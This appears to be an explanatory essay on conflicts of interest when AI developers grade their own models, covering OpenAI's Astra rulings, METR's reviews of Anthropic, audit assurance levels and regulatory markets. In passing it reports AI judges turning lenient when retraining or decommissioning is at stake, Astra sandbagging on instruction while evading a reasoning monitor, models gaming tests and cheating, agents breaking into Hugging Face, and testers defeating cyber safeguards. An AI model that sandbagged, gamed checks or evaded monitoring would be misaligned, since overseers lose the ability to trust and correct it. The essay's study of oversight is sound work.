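# Conflicts of interest in judging AI systems: when the one who decides the result gains from it

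## What a resolver is and how a stake can bend a verdict

A conflict of interest in judging an AI system arises when whoever decides the result of a test gains from a particular result. Leading AI developers test their own models for dangerous abilities and largely decide what the results mean. They also use language models to grade other language models' answers. The problem is older than AI. Accountants are paid by the companies whose books they check, and in some online betting markets the people who vote on what happened hold bets on the outcome.

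OpenAI had to make a decision of this kind in August 2026 about Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own safety rules, a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. A finding of Critical can therefore hold up research as well as sales. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on them, at all levels of severity, "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

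On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities, and it paused work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it ruled that Astra met the threshold. In expert-led tests, Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and run commands on the underlying computer. It had also chained several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release before the September ruling.

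That verdict went against the company's interest in an early launch. But in the same post, OpenAI ruled that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, which served that interest. Outsiders would find the ruling on safeguards much harder to check, because running an attack can prove that it works, but no single demonstration can establish that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on such questions, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

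A *resolver* is the person, firm, group of voters or model that decides what counts as the true result. A *rule-writer* sets the question, threshold or scoring rule that the resolver applies. OpenAI was both for Astra. *Ground truth* is the answer treated as correct when scoring a claim or a system. For Astra, it is what the model can actually do and what its safeguards can stop. A *stake* is anything the resolver gains or loses depending on the verdict. A *false pass* is a verdict that a system met a standard when it did not. OpenAI would have issued one if it had wrongly placed Astra below Critical, or if it was wrong about the safeguards.

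The arrangement is typical of the industry. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the policies of companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, most developers set capability thresholds and check model evaluation results against them.

### Kinds of stake

The most obvious stake is money, since a developer earns nothing from customers for a model it has not released. Timing is a separate stake, because a developer can lose its lead through a few weeks' delay even if the model eventually sells just as well. Rivalry adds to the pressure to release. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's 2025 revision of its framework allowed the company, under certain conditions, to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable protections.

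Concern for its reputation can bias a developer's verdict in either direction. A developer risks disgrace if it passes a dangerous model, but declaring a model dangerously capable also advertises its capability to customers. The Critical ruling on Astra is therefore weaker evidence of disinterested judgement than the delay alone would suggest.

Outside checkers have stakes too, chiefly in future contracts and continued access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that they expected future engagements to have different terms. A checker that hopes for more work or access could lose it by giving a harsh verdict, even if that hope doesn't affect its judgment.

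Whether a model can have a stake is less obvious. A language model that grades answers owns no shares, but its developer trained it to make rewarded outputs more likely. If the judge earned more reward for passing answers than for failing them, training will tend to produce a lenient judge, and in that sense the reward was a stake. Correlated errors can also lead a model to pass a bad answer, even when it has no stake in the verdict. For example, two models trained on much the same text may both have the wrong date for a battle, and one will then mark the other's answer correct.

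One way to separate the two is to keep the answer fixed and change only what the judge is told about the consequences of its verdict. *Context Over Content* (2026) reports such an experiment on three model judges. The judges called fewer responses unsafe when told that retraining or decommissioning was at issue. Their verdicts shifted towards leniency in 58 of 72 combinations of judge, consequence, response type and dataset, and the shift was largest for incorrect responses. Shared mistakes cannot explain the shift, because they were the same in every condition. A wish for a particular outcome could explain it, but the researchers suggest that any mention of consequences may trigger a habit of avoiding conflict, or that training models to be helpful may have made them lenient when much seems to depend on a grade. The experiment therefore shows that stated consequences can bend a model judge's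 verdict, but not that the model wants anything for itself.

### Where a stake can act

A resolver's stake can affect the result at several points before and after the judgement, even if the resolver falsifies nothing when judging. Most of these points involve choices that honest people also have to make.

A stake can first bend a verdict when the rule is written. On 18 August, between the two announcements about Astra, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had good reasons to, because most of the text dated from 2023 and models were approaching thresholds that had been hypothetical when it was drafted. Still, a company that redrafts a threshold while it holds the test results knows which wording its model would pass. OpenAI gave the same definition of Critical on 1 September as on 7 August,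 so the rewriting did not change the threshold for Astra. Such revisions are common. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons that have both changed since the company's previous risk report. A rule-writer can also leave room for later discretion by using words such as "many", "hardened" and "sufficiently".

The resolver may also choose the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built its own version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. This precaution was sensible, but it meant that OpenAI wrote the test it used to judge its own model. A poor choice of evidence is easier to see in an earlier Anthropic report,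 from February 2026. METR (2026) judged that the company's survey on model use gave little evidence, given its sample size and framing, and that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research.

A stake can bend a verdict most easily when the case is borderline. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research, is met when capabilities advance as far in one year as they otherwise would have in two and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the gain. In August 2026 Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) recounts that METR, which had access to the private version of Anthropic's risk report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures there. Anthropic's statement was true, but METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR's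 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

Readers went on disagreeing as newer data came in. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings for the year to October that Anthropic had already passed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and wrote in a personal capacity. On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Everyone involved could have been honest, because the estimate compares real progress with a baseline that nobody can observe directly, and no such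 estimate is precise enough to separate 1.97 from 2. The resolver therefore has to use judgement, and a stake can bias that judgement without contradicting any of the numbers.

Developers routinely make calls like this. Later in November, OpenAI rated its new model GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement and the related GPT-6.2 Sol below High. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, an otherwise critical commentary, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the company for admitting the High rating "rather than dodging".

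A resolver also decides when to stop testing. Suppose a model should fail a test but passes by chance one time in ten. A developer that accepts the first result will issue a false pass 10% of the time. If it instead investigates every fail, finds some flaw in the set-up and reruns the test, up to five runs in all, the chance of a false pass rises to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Each run is honest and each repair may be justified, but the verdict is biased because the developer examines unwelcome results more closely than welcome ones. With Astra, OpenAI kept testing for more than three weeks after an unwelcome preliminary result, and the further tests confirmed that result.

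Last, someone decides what to publish. According to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers can "substantially influence the timing, scope, and publication" of outside assessments that draw on confidential information. Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or cut any part of it. It made no cuts, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but readers who cannot see the material can't tell whether the redactions were necessary or just convenient for Anthropic. METR did keep the right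 to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

### When a false verdict pays

A small model from the economics of crime helps to sort out the remedies. Suppose that a resolver knows that the true answer is "fail" and considers reporting "pass". Let G be its gain from the false pass, p the chance that someone catches it, and L its loss in that event. If an honest report brings nothing, a false one brings G − pL on average. A calculating resolver therefore reports falsely when

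G > p × L.

This assumes that the resolver keeps its gain even after exposure. If exposure would wipe out the gain as well, L should include it.

In an invented example, a false pass lets a developer launch earlier, which is worth $40 million to it. Exposure would cost it $200 million, and the chance of exposure is 10%. The expected loss is 0.1 × $200 million = $20 million, which is less than $40 million, so the false pass pays. The result would reverse if the gain were small enough, or if the cost or chance of exposure were high enough.

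Independence lowers G. An outside firm on a fixed fee gets none of the $40 million. If it hopes for a repeat contract worth $1 million, then at the same 10% chance of exposure, a potential loss of more than $10 million will keep it honest. The firm doesn't have to be perfectly independent for this to work, though a small firm may have little to lose.

Back-checks, which are second, independent measurements of a sample of cases, raise p, the chance of detection. Suppose a regulator re-tests a randomly chosen quarter of all verdicts after the fact and catches four in five of the false ones it re-tests. The back-checks alone then have a 20% chance of detecting a false verdict. If they are independent of the original 10% chance of detection, p rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%. The expected loss rises to $56 million, and the false pass is no longer profitable.

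Deposits and legal liability raise L, but the L required grows quickly as detection becomes rarer. With p still at 10%, L would have to exceed $400 million, so the developer would need to put up more than $200 million on top of what it already stood to lose.

Both p and L depend on someone being able to establish the ground truth later. If a developer had called an acceleration of 1.97 a pass, hardly anyone could have proved the developer wrong, and even a large penalty doesn't deter people if nobody can trigger it.

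The model also describes a resolver who knows the truth and conceals it. But many resolvers with a stake will sincerely believe the convenient answer, because they find favourable evidence a little more persuasive and unfavourable tests a little more suspect. Psychologists have studied this kind of bias in experiments with auditors. Resolvers who don't notice their bias don't think they are lying, so a higher p or L may not change the verdict, although the prospect of review may encourage more care. Removing the stake does not require the resolver to notice the bias.

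The law has long had a maxim that no one should be judge in their own cause (*nemo iudex in causa sua*). In 1852 the House of Lords applied it to a Lord Chancellor who had ruled in a canal company's case while owning shares in the company, though nobody suggested that the shares had influenced him. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule, one of the maxim's critics, argues that its costs sometimes outweigh its benefits.

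### Bias and random error

Adding more judges reduces random error. Suppose a safety test has a pass mark of 70 and a system's true score is 67, so it should fail. If graders' scores scatter around the true score with a standard deviation of 10 points, a single grader will wrongly pass the system about 38% of the time. Averaging the scores of 100 independent graders reduces the standard deviation to 1 point and the chance of a false pass to about 0.1%.

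Suppose every grader has the same stake in a pass, and it adds 5 points to each score, so that the scores centre on 72. A single grader then passes the system 58% of the time, and the panel of 100 passes it 98% of the time. Averaging reduces the scatter but not the 5 points, so the panel is wrong more often than a single grader, and its close agreement makes the error look like a reliable result.

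## The case for letting developers grade themselves

Developers who grade their own models do not deny that they might favour a pass. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against "self-confirmation" as one reason to use outside testers. Developers argue that outsiders should add evidence but the company should decide the result, because it knows the model best and has strong reasons of its own to get the answer right. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, wrote that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" a company's internal safety processes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) likewise treats outside tests as "additional evidence" for claims about a model, though it also calls their role critical.

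### From threshold to system card

In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI picks the dangers it will track (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and describes how each could lead to severe harm. The internal Safety Advisory Group approves these descriptions. It also reviews proposed changes to the framework, including its thresholds, but the company's leadership decides whether to make them. In biology, for example, a model reaches the High threshold if it can meaningfully help a novice, someone with only basic technical training, create a known biological threat.

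A direct test would mean helping novices to make a weapon, so staff choose substitute tests and decide in advance what score on each counts as a warning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four such tests for the High threshold. One is a set of 322 virology questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Its warning score is 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile achieved, and Astra scored 56%.

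Other results needed more interpretation. On 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory work, Astra scored 63%, below the warning score of 80%. But it had refused to answer many of them, and a model may refuse questions it could have answered. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. The company used this more cautious figure, which put Astra over the warning score on three of the four tests. It therefore treated the model as High.

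Staff compile such results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group may conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper investigation, which can include outside tests. It considers the scores along with all the other evidence, so the scores alone don't determine its conclusion.

When a model is over a threshold, staff write a second report. It lists the ways harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. The company also sets the pass mark for each safeguard. In one set of tests, OpenAI tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking. The model refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The advisory group has to judge whether such a figure is good enough, given the other safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence or call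 for stronger safeguards.

The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then makes the decision. Under the OpenAI framework, the same leadership appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms and can decide without consulting the group. The board can reverse the decision. No step requires consent from anyone outside the company and its board, and outsiders test a release only if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it and suitable testers are available.

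Finally, the company publishes a system card, which sets out the tests, the results and the reasons for release, with any redactions it considers necessary. Astra's card includes findings from SecureBio, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the security company Irregular. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers' frameworks typically have the same two stages, capability tests followed by safeguard tests, and internal teams carry out both. New laws have not replaced this procedure. OpenAI (2026) kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation when it published a companion document on how its practices fit California's and the EU's requirements.

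### What insiders know

A model's score depends heavily on *elicitation*, the work of drawing out what it can do. On long tasks, much of this work goes into the *harness*, the software that gives the model tools, preserves its notes and lets it retry after mistakes. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better in simulated cyberattacks when the harness condensed earlier steps and kept the relevant parts in view. Scores also depend on how many tokens, or fragments of text, the model is allowed to process. In a UK AI Security Institute test, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest limit tested.

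An evaluator with a poor harness or a small budget will underestimate the model. In a test for dangerous abilities, that error can let a dangerous model pass, just as a conflict of interest can.

Insiders can also investigate how a model arrived at its score, which can reveal behavior that isn't visible from the score alone. By reading transcripts of a protein-design test, OpenAI discovered that some versions of the model had worked out how many correct answers each question had from a variable name in the test software that contained "single_true". In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one and used that to break in.

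Some tests also need equipment that few outsiders have. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and retrain, OpenAI retrained it to be as dangerous as possible, to find out whether a malicious user could push it to High. The company asked outsiders to review its methods instead of repeating the work because, it said, few organizations outside the major labs had the necessary infrastructure and expertise. The reviewers' advice changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting some of their recommendations.

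However, developers can pass on much of this knowledge. OpenAI gives evaluators guidance on elicitation and, when they need it, access to a model's reasoning. Testers at the UK institute used OpenAI's coding tool to build a harness that defeated GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards on every malicious request the company supplied. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, then cut the estimate to about 6 after its reviewers discounted successes the model achieved by cheating.

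A developer can also use its expertise to get the result it wants. If it knows which harness brings out a dangerous ability, it also knows which one would leave that ability hidden.

### Secrecy and speed

To measure a dangerous ability, testers often need a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests, which is the version a criminal would most like to steal. Every outside organisation with access adds people and machines that could leak it. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises developers to give assessors only the information they need, and only after the assessors have shown they can protect it. Developers sometimes accept the risk. SecureBio, for example, tested a version of Astra without the usual refusals. The security argument therefore supports limiting how many outsiders get access, and how much they get, better than it supports excluding them.

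Developers can also replace a test as soon as it stops being useful. For Astra, OpenAI retired two cybersecurity tests because recent models had neared the maximum score. It also dropped two of its three tests for Critical biological capability and added three new ones. A regulator that had written the old tests into a standard would have had to revise that standard. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum reported that the field had no technical standards for such evaluations, which made results from different assessors hard to compare.

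The same freedom lets a company drop a test that produces an unwelcome result. That did not happen with the biology tests. OpenAI reported Astra's scores on the two tests it was retiring, and both were far below the warning levels (0% against 30% on one and 11% against 90% on the other). Astra also scored below the warning levels on all four tests in the new set. But OpenAI had chosen those levels too, and it acknowledged that setting them was difficult. For the three new tests, it drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

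### Who pays for a disaster

A developer that releases a dangerous system will suffer if something goes wrong. In the earlier model, this means its loss L may be large even without a legal penalty. A disaster can also expose a false pass without any auditor, which raises p.

OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 gives this argument some support. During a cybersecurity test, the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded to the break-in and to the first warnings about Astra. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned training run for longer, and reported "great cost and delays" to its research. The new monitoring alone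 used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

Still, much of this spending came after an incident that had harmed another company. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company that caused such harm could lose no more than it has, and most of the victims would be outsiders, so its interest in avoiding a disaster is real but smaller than the public's.

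Publication can partly compensate by letting others criticise the company's reasoning. OpenAI's system card for Astra includes a result that casts doubt on capability tests in general. Researchers told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was underperforming. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught Astra less than 11% of the time, but caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect a model that covertly underperformed.

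A company that published only flattering results would have left that out. But readers can check the reasoning in a system card more easily than the scores. Several of Astra's tests used unpublished questions or data. This guards against leaked answers, but it also prevents most outsiders from rerunning the tests.

### Impartiality as one good among several

Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, offers a more general defence of letting interested parties decide. Writing about American public law, Vermeule argues that pointing out a conflict of interest doesn't settle an argument, and calls the maxim against judging one's own cause a "misleading half-truth". A critic must also ask whether anyone could avoid the conflict and, if so, whether avoiding it would be better overall.

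Sometimes no independent judge is available. Reformers who object to legislators drawing their own electoral districts want independent commissions to do it, but politicians appoint the commissioners and may remove them. Arizona's governor and state senate dismissed the head of such a commission in 2011. In AI, someone would also have to appoint an outside judge, and that person or body could have a stake in the result.

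Even when an impartial decider is available, it may know less than one with a stake in the result. Vermeule argues that people with a stake in a decision have the greatest incentive to learn about it. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the US Supreme Court let a state medical board rule on charges against doctors it had investigated. The Court feared that a general ban on combining investigation and judgment would destroy too many procedures that worked well. A developer has a similar claim to expertise, since it studies its models to improve and sell them.

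Impartial judgment can also be slower. Alexander Hamilton defended the president's power to pardon traitors, even though some of them might be the president's allies. He argued that a well-timed pardon could end a rebellion, while a legislature would take too long to assemble. OpenAI's first warning about Astra shows how fast a developer can move when it decides for itself. The relevant test results came in over a few days, and OpenAI announced its conclusion the day after reaching it.

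The third drawback is lost motivation, or lost "energy", the term Vermeule takes from Hamilton. Self-interest can drive people to do useful work that a disinterested official would neglect. A developer that fears a disaster, for instance, may keep looking for flaws after an inspector with a checklist would have stopped.

Another argument for self-grading is that outside judges are expensive. In the early rounds of local tennis tournaments, players call their own lines because referees cost too much. Each player has some reason to be fair, since the opponent can retaliate with bad calls. But Vermeule adds that self-serving calls multiply near the end of the match, when few points are left for retaliation. Developers lack even this check, because they do not grade one another's models.

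These arguments don't justify leaving interested parties unchecked. Vermeule would add precautions as long as each one does more good than harm, and some precautions let the interested party keep making the decision. The US Constitution, for example, lets each house of Congress expel its own members, but only by a two-thirds vote. A comparable rule for AI would let developers judge their own systems but require a wider margin of safety for a pass.

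One weakness of the comparison with public institutions is that the public cannot vote out an AI company's leaders. The delegates who let Congress set its own pay expected voters to notice if it was greedy. A developer would need other checks in place of elections.

Vermeule's reasoning therefore favours self-grading only if two factual claims are true. The first is that developers grade themselves roughly accurately, even in borderline cases where they gain a great deal from a pass. If their grades were badly biased, relying on them would be unsafe even if outsiders' grades were worse. The second is that outsiders would do worse overall, counting their mistakes in elicitation, the delays they cause and the secrets they might leak. If outsiders could grade just as well and the drawbacks were tolerable, there would be little reason to accept the developer's conflict of interest.

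## The case for independent auditors

Even if developers graded themselves accurately, outsiders would have trouble confirming it. Suppose a reader thinks that 80 of every 100 new models are safe and that any evaluator would pass all of those. If the reader suspects that the developer would also pass three in four of the unsafe ones, then 95 models would pass, 80 of them safe. A pass from the developer would raise the reader's confidence in a model from 80% to only about 84%. A pass from an auditor whom the reader trusts to catch nine in ten unsafe models would raise it to about 98%. The developer may be just as strict as the auditor, but a reader who cannot verify this would still be only about 84% confident.

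An auditor with no stake in the result would be useful even if its verdicts were no more accurate than the developer's, because sceptics could act on them. But this only works if the auditor is competent. If poor testing made it miss three in four unsafe models, readers would learn no more from its pass than from the developer's.

Brundage and colleagues argue that developers know their systems but lack credibility when they assess them, and that more credible outside assessors often lack access. Without a credible check, customers, investors and insurers can't tell developers who pay for safety work from careless ones who make the same claims while spending less. Brundage and colleagues also expect audits to make verdicts more accurate, since outsiders are less prone to groupthink. Government testers in Britain and the United States have found problems that developers fixed before release.

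The paper appeared in January 2026 with the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit co-founded by Miles Brundage, who had spent seven years at OpenAI. AI companies "kind of write their own rules", Brundage told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. AVERI wants to develop standards for audits, not to sell audits itself. But advocates of auditing have interests too. Brundage disclosed in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute's donors include an AI insurer and that several developers have offered it free use of their models. Some of the paper's co-authors work for evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, that could gain work if audits became standard.

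### What an audit would cover

Under the proposal, auditors would check whether a developer's safety and security claims are true. They would also judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover the risks of misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms from interacting with AI, such as emotional dependence.

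Auditors would examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can give a false picture of the company overall. A developer may guard its public product well while its staff use an internal version with far broader permissions. It may also give a model a new tool, or loosen a filter, a week after the auditor tested it. The safeguards on a public product also don't protect against a thief who copies the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and runs the model without those safeguards. The audit would therefore extend to how the company makes decisions and uses its computing hardware. A large gap in the hardware records could be a sign of an undisclosed model.

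Independent auditors need deep access. Depending on the audit, the company might have to let them test versions of a model without safeguards, examine the model's internal workings, read incident reports and meeting notes, and interview staff. To prevent leaks, auditors could work on the company's premises, and only some of the team might see the most sensitive material. The company should not be able to watch the auditors' tests, because it could then train its models to pass them. If the company refuses access without good reason, the auditors should count that against it.

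### Four levels of assurance

The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each audit report would state its level, so readers know how much they can conclude from it.

| Level | Time and access | What a reader could believe | What the reader must still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of one system, plus some internal documents | Standard tests found no glaring problem | The company's own statements, and that no dangerous ability escaped the standard tests |
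| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, with logs, decision records and staff interviews | The company ran its tests as described and did not pick out the favourable results | That the areas nobody sampled are similar, and that the company is not deceiving the auditors |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine any decision | The company has no undisclosed major training runs and has concealed little of importance | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent |
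| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company is keeping to the rules, even if it would cheat given the chance | That nobody has found a way to cheat that the designers did not foresee |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That is much weaker than saying the system can't help. At AAL-2, the auditor might add that it had reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure.

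Audits at the two lower levels can catch mistakes and carelessness, but only those at the upper two are designed to detect deliberate deception. A developer trying to hide an unwelcome result might well pass an AAL-2 audit.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every developer whose models are within a year of the state of the art, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They thought AAL-1 could be achieved immediately and that, with enough investment, AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

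### The parts of independence

An outside auditor that takes no money from a company can still depend on it for access. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual public funding, so it doesn't need fees from developers. But when Brundage and colleagues wrote, developers took part in outside testing voluntarily, so the institute needed their goodwill to see their next unreleased models. Even if it has never softened a finding to keep that access, a sceptical reader can't be sure of that.

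Besides controlling access, a developer can hold other powers over its auditor, including the power to select it. A developer that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one, even if the fee is fixed and the auditor owns no shares in the company. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms to make this harder, and AAL-4 would involve several independently selected teams.

An auditor's fee should not depend on the verdict, but that isn't enough to protect the auditor's independence if one client supplies much of its income. In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees. Frontier AI has so few developers that a specialist firm could struggle to stay below that limit. With six equal clients and no other business, it would get about 17% of its income from each. The paper accepts that AI may need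 a higher limit.

It also calls for progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors that bypass the company being audited, such as through insurers or an industry levy. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum contributing first. This could prevent any one developer from cutting off a critic's income, but evaluators would still depend on the industry as a whole for funding.

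Whoever sets the scope of an audit decides which failures the auditor can find. Companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence complained in a talk summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. If an outsider only re-marks those tests, the company no longer grades itself but still chooses what is tested. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures and pass marks, and widen the inquiry if they found something unexpected. Auditors would still need enough access to answer all the questions they chose to ask. Fathom, an organisation that promotes private verification of AI, points out in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that the access an evaluator gets shapes its whole method.

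The right to publish matters because people can't use a verdict they never see, even if it is accurate. Under the proposal, the company's board would receive the full report. The company could publish a summary with the auditor's statement that it is fair, and an arbitrator could settle disputes over redactions. The company could correct factual errors in a draft, but the auditor would keep a record of its objections.

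A developer's power to dismiss its auditor can undermine all these rights, since an auditor that is free to publish this year may still fear being replaced next year. Multi-year contracts, as at AAL-3, would reduce that fear. The paper also recommends that access agreements specify in advance when a company may withdraw access.

An auditor that sells other services to the same client, such as consulting, could lose that business as well as the audit fee. The paper recommends a strict boundary between the two kinds of work, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Under its proposal, lead auditors could not directly own shares in the company they audit. Other team members could if they disclosed it, because so many experts hold such shares that a complete ban might leave too few auditors.

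These safeguards become stricter at higher levels, but the audited company may fund its own audit at any level below AAL-3. A developer could therefore meet the paper's near-term goals while choosing and paying its own auditor, an arrangement the paper blames for recurring problems in other industries. As a partial remedy, the paper proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies. The new body would inspect audits and could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

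### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, would give private checkers more power and let them compete. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University and an adviser to AVERI, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic. In their scheme, a government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators that can show they achieve them. AI companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but they may choose which one and may switch. The regulators work out the detailed requirements and tests, and governments could authorise them to collect fines. (SB 813, a California bill based on this idea, offered companies that complied protection from liability, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Private Governance*.)

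Hadfield and Clark apply the scheme to biological weapons. A government would appoint a panel of experts to license firms that do red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. To be licensed, a firm would have to show that its methods justify high confidence that a model can resist the best known attacks. Every developer of frontier models would need a contract with a licensed firm from a set date. The panel would judge the firms by their results and let them choose their methods.

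The hope is that competition will draw money and talent into better tests, which governments are poorly placed to invent. The government's job should also get easier, because it might have to watch five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. Regulators would also have a reason to report rivals that cheated.

But the developer would still select its regulator, pay it and be able to replace it, so it may prefer the one that is easiest to satisfy. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that regulators may "skimp on performance to win the business of targets", meaning the companies they regulate. They answer that regulators should compete only on cost and efficiency, because any regulator that fell short of the government's goals would lose its licence.

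That threat is only as effective as the government's supervision. Hadfield and Clark cite two examples of weak supervision in other industries. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were protected from liability for their errors. Before the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the US aviation regulator had too little money to properly oversee the company's certification of its own aircraft.

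Supervision also requires results that a government can measure. A lax regulator of self-driving cars will soon have worse accident figures than a strict one, but if the goal is to prevent a biological attack, both may have clean records for years.

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a game-theory model to study how a government could pay regulators to be careful. In the model, careful checking costs a regulator more than it can recover from AI companies, so without government money regulators choose to be careless. Companies know whether their regulator is careful. If careful checking is good enough at catching unsafe companies, they behave safely only under a careful regulator.

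If careful checking costs a regulator 1 unit and the government pays every regulator 2 units, a careful regulator keeps 1 and a careless one keeps 2, so regulators gain by being careless. Replacing the flat payment with a bounty of 2 units for each unsafe company caught doesn't fix this, because companies under a careful regulator behave safely, so the regulator has no unsafe companies to catch. The careful regulator then loses 1 unit, while the careless one breaks even.

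Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. If the payment is 2 units and careful checking costs 1, a careful regulator keeps 1 unit. A careless one keeps 2 if its failure stays hidden and nothing if the government discovers it. Careful checking is therefore more profitable on average only if the government discovers more than half of such failures. If it discovered only one in ten, it would have to offer each regulator more than 10 units to make careful checking more profitable.

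## The case for making wrong verdicts expensive

A regulator that loses its payment if it misses an unsafe company has a reason to be careful, even if it would rather be lenient. Some blockchain designers apply the same idea to the resolver. They let people judge even if they gain from one of the verdicts, but try to make a wrong verdict cost them more than it brings in. In the earlier model, this leaves the gain G unchanged and raises the loss L.

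Under this approach, nobody has to find an impartial judge or prove that a judge is impartial. Such proof is often impossible on a blockchain, because a voter can bet from an account that nobody can link to them. A stake can even help, because checking evidence takes effort and people who lose money by getting the answer wrong have a reason to make that effort.

### How UMA settles a bet

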